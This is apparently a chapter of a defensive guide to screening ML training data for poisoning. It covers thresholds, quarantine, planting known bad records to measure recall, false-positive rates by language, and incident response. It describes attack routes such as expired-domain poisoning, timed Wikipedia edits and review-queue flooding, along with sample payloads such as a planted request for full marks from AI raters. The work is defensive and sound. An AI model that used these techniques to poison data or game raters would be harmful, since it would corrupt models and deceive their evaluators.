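Examining a model's weights avoids the need to ask it the right question. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model from its weights alone, including traits that never appeared in the images used as a test. The traits were simple, such as a favourite animal. A team that keeps the weights from before and after each training run can at least apply better methods of this kind when they exist.

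## Setting thresholds, handling rejects and testing the checks

When a check flags a record, the team can reject the whole batch, drop the record, repair it, or quarantine it until someone has read it.

### Choosing a response

| Problem | Usual response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program can't parse the file | refuse the file | after one error, the program may be wrong about where the next record starts |
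| A few records break the schema | drop them and tell the supplier | the rule gives an exact answer, so there is nothing to review |
| Many records break the schema | refuse the batch | the export is probably faulty, so the records that pass may be wrong too |
| A text looks suspicious | quarantine the record | the flag is often wrong, and a real attack needs investigating |
| The supplier is doubtful | quarantine everything from that supplier, including earlier deliveries | the records may all look normal individually |

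If 12 of the birdwatching club's 40,000 sightings have a word where the count should be, the team can drop them, but if 9,000 do, the club needs to export the data again. It helps to set the limit in advance, at 1% for example, because a team waiting for a late delivery will be tempted to raise it. With a web crawl, the team just drops any page it can't parse.

Repairing data is risky when the program guesses the correct value and doesn't report the change. Suppose an American enters 03/04/2026, meaning 4 March. A program that expects the day first reads it as 3 April. When the next entry is 03/25/2026, the program swaps the numbers because there is no 25th month, and gets 25 March. Both dates now look valid, but the first is 30 days off. A silent repair also hides the fault from the supplier, who will repeat it, and may remove the only evidence of an attack.

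Repair is safe when only one result is correct, as with NFC normalisation. The team still needs to keep the original and count the repairs. The NSA recommends storing every lasting change as a new entry that documents what changed.

NSA also advises that "suspicious data should not be stored", which seems to rule out quarantine. That makes sense for the storage that training jobs read, but deleting every suspicious record would leave nothing to investigate. NSA itself lets dataset curators flag altered data for review instead of removing it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, suggests in *Development-time threats* keeping training data from outside sources in a separate, restricted area. A quarantine can work the same way, with no access for training jobs and a deadline for deciding on each item. Items still undecided by then stay out of the training set. For material the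 team shouldn't keep, such as stolen medical records, it can store just a hash and the decision.

### Setting a threshold

A lower threshold catches more bad records but gives reviewers more to read. The number of reviewers needed is

reviewers = submissions per day × share flagged × minutes per review / minutes each reviewer works per day

Suppose the gardening company now receives 20,000 question-and-answer pairs a day, and 40 of them are bad. Each review takes three minutes, and each reviewer can read for six hours a day.

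| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 3% | 0.6% |
| Records to review | 600 | 120 |
| Reviewers needed | 5 | 1 |
| Bad records caught | 36 | 24 |
| Bad records missed | 4 | 16 |
| Good records flagged | 564 | 96 |

Each day, the strict setting catches 12 more bad records but takes 24 more hours of reading, or two hours per extra catch. If a reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, each extra catch costs $80, so the strict setting is worthwhile if a missed record does more than $80 of damage on average.

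The same figures can guide the decision on a single record. Let p be the probability that the record is bad. Suppose a good pair costs $5 to replace, a review costs $2 and the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are then

- accept: 80p
- review: 2
- drop unread: 5(1 − p)

Accepting an item is cheapest when p is below 2.5%, dropping it is cheapest when p is above 60%, and reading it is cheapest in between. A crawled page is usually worth far less than the $2 it costs to read, so it makes sense to read only a small sample of flagged pages to see what the filter is catching.

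A detector's score is rarely a probability, so the team can estimate p by reading a sample of records from each range of scores and counting the bad ones. The damage figure is harder to estimate, especially for a backdoor, where the harm isn't proportional to the number of misses. Working backwards from a setting can be more useful. A company that chooses the lenient setting is acting as if a miss costs less than $80, and its managers can ask whether they believe that.

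A real review queue had similar proportions. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes a commercial detector of fraudulent websites that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 deliberate attempts to fool the detector among 4,600 such cases. At three minutes per case, reviewing them all would take 230 hours, or 2.3 hours per attempt found. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images, so a review queue can be useful even if it would miss a more sophisticated attack.

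#### When the queue is too long

With the strict setting and only one reviewer, the backlog would grow by 480 records a day. It is safer for the company to leave the excess in quarantine than to have its software loosen the threshold whenever the queue fills up, because an attacker could flood the queue with harmless but unusual records and then send poisoned ones. If most of the excess comes from one supplier, a reviewer can decide about the supplier instead of reading every record.

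Past results can help reduce false alarms. Chen and colleagues added a feature to PrismaDV that looks for batches that failed a test even though the program using them ran correctly. It traces each failure to the assumption behind the test and uses these cases to improve the system's prompts. This works for a program that crashes on bad data, but a model with a backdoor can finish training and behave normally. A successful training run is therefore no reason to relax a check for poison.

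### Planting known bad records

Reading a random sample of accepted records is a poor way to measure recall when bad records are rare. At the strict setting, 19,400 records pass each day and four of them are bad, so a sample of 300 would usually contain none. A team can get a better estimate by planting bad records in a separate copy of a recent batch, as in the survival test for web filters. These are harmless imitations of what an attacker might send, such as a recipe containing a request for full marks from AI raters, or invisible characters that spell "hello". The team keeps a list of them where the checks can't use it, and stores the copy where no training job can read it. After the test, it deletes the copy and searches the real training set for the planted records, in both original and cleaned form.

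Suppose the checks catch 180 of 200 planted records, a recall of 90%. Another 200 would give a slightly different figure, so the result needs a margin of error. One common choice is the Wilson interval. For a measured recall r and n planted records, its limits are

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95% interval, which means about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. Here the interval runs from about 85% to 93%.

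If the checks catch all 300 of 300 planted records, the miss rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A 1% miss rate would let through about 250 of 25,000 poisoned records. In general, if the checks catch all n planted records, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 planted records with no misses.

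These figures apply only to payloads like the planted ones. An average over different kinds can be especially misleading:

| Planted records | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 150 of 150 | 100% | 98–100% |
| Reworded false claims | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| All | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |

An attacker who knows about these checks will send reworded claims, so 60% is the more relevant figure. The calculation also assumes that the records are independent, but the team learns little more from fifty versions of one false claim than from a single version.

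The attacks on outlier detectors showed that success against well-known attacks proves little. A colleague who knows how the checks work should therefore write some of the planted records and try to get them past the checks.

Rare poison is harder to detect, so the team can test the checks on separate copies of the data, each with a different number of planted records. The team also needs to replace the planted records from time to time, because engineers who keep adjusting the checks to catch the same 200 will eventually catch them all without making the data much safer.

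### False positives by language, dialect and source

To measure false positives, the team runs the checks on records that people have already judged to be good. A low average can hide a high rate for a small group, as in this invented example:

| Good records | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British English | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Nigerian English | 600 | 30 | 5% |
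| Welsh | 400 | 25 | 6.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

A good Welsh answer is about 12 times as likely to be flagged as a good British English one, even though the overall rate of 1% looks acceptable. The Welsh rate is less certain because it is based on only 400 answers, but its interval of about 4% to 9% is still clearly above the British English rate.

Giving Welsh its own, more lenient threshold would be the quickest fix, but an attacker could exploit it by writing in Welsh. Sending the flagged answers to someone who reads Welsh avoids this problem. A very low flag rate can also be a bad sign, because the detector may not work in Welsh. The team therefore needs planted records in each language too.

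Results can also differ by source. A filter tuned on answers from professional gardeners may flag hobbyists' answers for their spelling, and one tuned on typed text may flag scanned books. People judging which records are good should not know what the filter decided, or they may be inclined to agree with it.

### Signs that a check has stopped working

A flag rate that falls to zero usually means the check is broken. If a check normally flags 3% of records, the chance that it would flag none of the next 1,000 is less than one in a trillion, assuming the records are independent. A more likely explanation is that someone renamed a field and the check is now reading an empty one. Some software also treats a crashed detector as having found nothing. It is safer to hold the records until the detector is running again.

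Other signs are easy to overlook:

- Reviewers approve everything, or the typical review takes ten seconds instead of three minutes.
- The numbers of accepted, dropped, refused and quarantined records don't add up to the number that arrived.
- The number of automatic repairs rises sharply.
- A supplier's suspicious records stop being flagged soon after the team explained exactly why it had rejected some.

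A reviewer who approves every record could be right if the queue contains only false alarms. The team can check by adding a few known bad records to the queue and having software remove them afterwards, whatever the reviewer decides. Suppliers need exact messages about schema errors, but the team should not give them detector scores, which would help an attacker improve the next attempt.

NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes are more likely to be ordinary drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be a deliberate attack. The speed of a change is weak evidence either way. One of NSA's own examples of drift is a switch from miles to kilometres, which is abrupt, and an attacker can make gradual changes by adding a few records at a time.

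### Acting on a late discovery

Suppose the gardening company trains a model in March and learns in June that one supplier had been planting praise for teapots. To respond, it needs records that it can no longer create:

| What the company stored | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the original and cleaned text | Do we have this exact record? |
| Supplier's account, source address and time of arrival | What else came from the same place? |
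| Version and result of every check | Which records has the newest check never examined? |
| Name of anyone who repaired or approved the record | Who can explain the decision? |
| Dataset version used in each training run | Which models learned from it? |
| Recipients of each dataset and model | Whom do we need to tell? |

Much of this list matches official advice. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends recording who changed the training data, what they changed and when. OWASP's *Input threats* lists similar details for the document collections that chatbots search. The NSA also recommends making the log signed and append-only, so that nobody can secretly rewrite it. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the database.

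#### Data that changes after approval

Some public datasets contain only web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. If a site's owner lets the domain name expire, someone else can buy it and replace the content. According to the NSA, buying enough expired domains to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000 and sometimes only $60. As a defence, the curator can publish a hash of each item, and the user can discard any download that doesn't match. This also discards pages that changed for innocent reasons, such as a corrected spelling mistake. Hash checks don't work for a fresh web crawl, because there is no approved version to compare it with.

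Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles twice a month at known times, so someone can make a false edit just before a copy is made and leave editors no time to undo it. The NSA cites an estimate that such edits could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. It recommends copying articles in a random order, or freezing edits until volunteers have reviewed them.

#### Finding and removing the damage

The company should rescan its stored data whenever it adds a check. The NSA recommends sanitising data before every training run, which takes less work if the log shows which records have already been through the latest version of the checks. Hashes find only exact copies of a bad record, so the company also needs to search for reworded versions and read other deliveries from the same supplier. Limiting how much each supplier can contribute keeps this work manageable.

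Sometimes the first evidence of bad training data is a strange answer from the finished model. NIST describes "poison forensics", a technique that traces the misbehaviour back to the training records responsible. It needs the exact data that the model trained on, so a company that has deleted its training set can't use it.

Deleting the bad records doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The company can return to an older model while it trains a replacement. If the supplier's records first entered training 60% of the way through, the company can restart from a copy of the model saved just before that point and repeat only the last 40%. Faster "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model instead, but NIST notes that they give weaker guarantees.

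Models that keep learning from their users need the quickest response. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because users had corrupted it through the Twitter conversations it learned from. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. NIST points out that both attacks relied on the systems' continuous updates.

Anyone who downloaded the dataset or built on the model also needs to know about the bad records. A useful notice lists the affected versions and hashes of the bad records, so recipients can search their own copies without receiving the text again. Hashes of short private details such as phone numbers aren't safe to publish, because anyone could hash every possible number and find the match.

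### Legal duties and voluntary advice

Most official texts on this subject are advice. NIST calls its taxonomy voluntary guidance. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA only encourages organisations to review the data security guidance it published with NSA and other partners. OWASP's list of major risks and MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI and defences against them, have no legal force either. ETSI, a European standards organisation, uses "shall" in its AI security standard, EN 304 223, but the standard binds only companies that choose to follow it or agree to it in a contract.

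| Text | Legal duty? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | no | check downloads against hashes, filter data, trace poison after an attack |
| NSA and partners' guidance | no | sanitise before every training run, sign datasets, log changes |
| OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* | no | track origins, vet suppliers, keep versions, look for anomalies |
| MITRE ATLAS | no | remove or repair poisoned data, keep each dataset's history |
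| ETSI EN 304 223 | no | check and sanitise data, record the source and date of public data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | yes, for high-risk systems | manage data quality, take suitable measures against poisoning |

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act create legal duties, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. A gardening assistant would normally fall outside them. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data.

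Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

In OWASP's updated list, data and model poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth and now includes the misuse of fine-tuning, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports. Three-quarters of the ranking comes from a vote by practitioners and the rest from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases. The drop doesn't show that poisoning has become less dangerous, because those databases contain only problems that someone has noticed, and MITRE's *Poison Training Data* warns that weaknesses planted this way may be hard to detect.

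None of these texts explains how to sanitise data well enough to remove poison. PromptRiskDB, which republishes entries from ATLAS, gives MITRE's advice to "detect and remove or remediate poisoned training data". It includes a filter and a content policy but no method for finding the poison. OWASP recommends anomaly detection without naming a detector or a threshold, and AWS recommends filtering and sanitisation in general terms. NSA is more specific, listing filtering, sampling and normalisation, but a team could do all three and still miss poisoned data. NIST says that finding poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

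NSA asks for evidence that a team's filters work, such as test results, which a team can provide now. The results of a planted-record test would count if the team also reports which payloads it planted, how many, and how often the same filters flagged good records.
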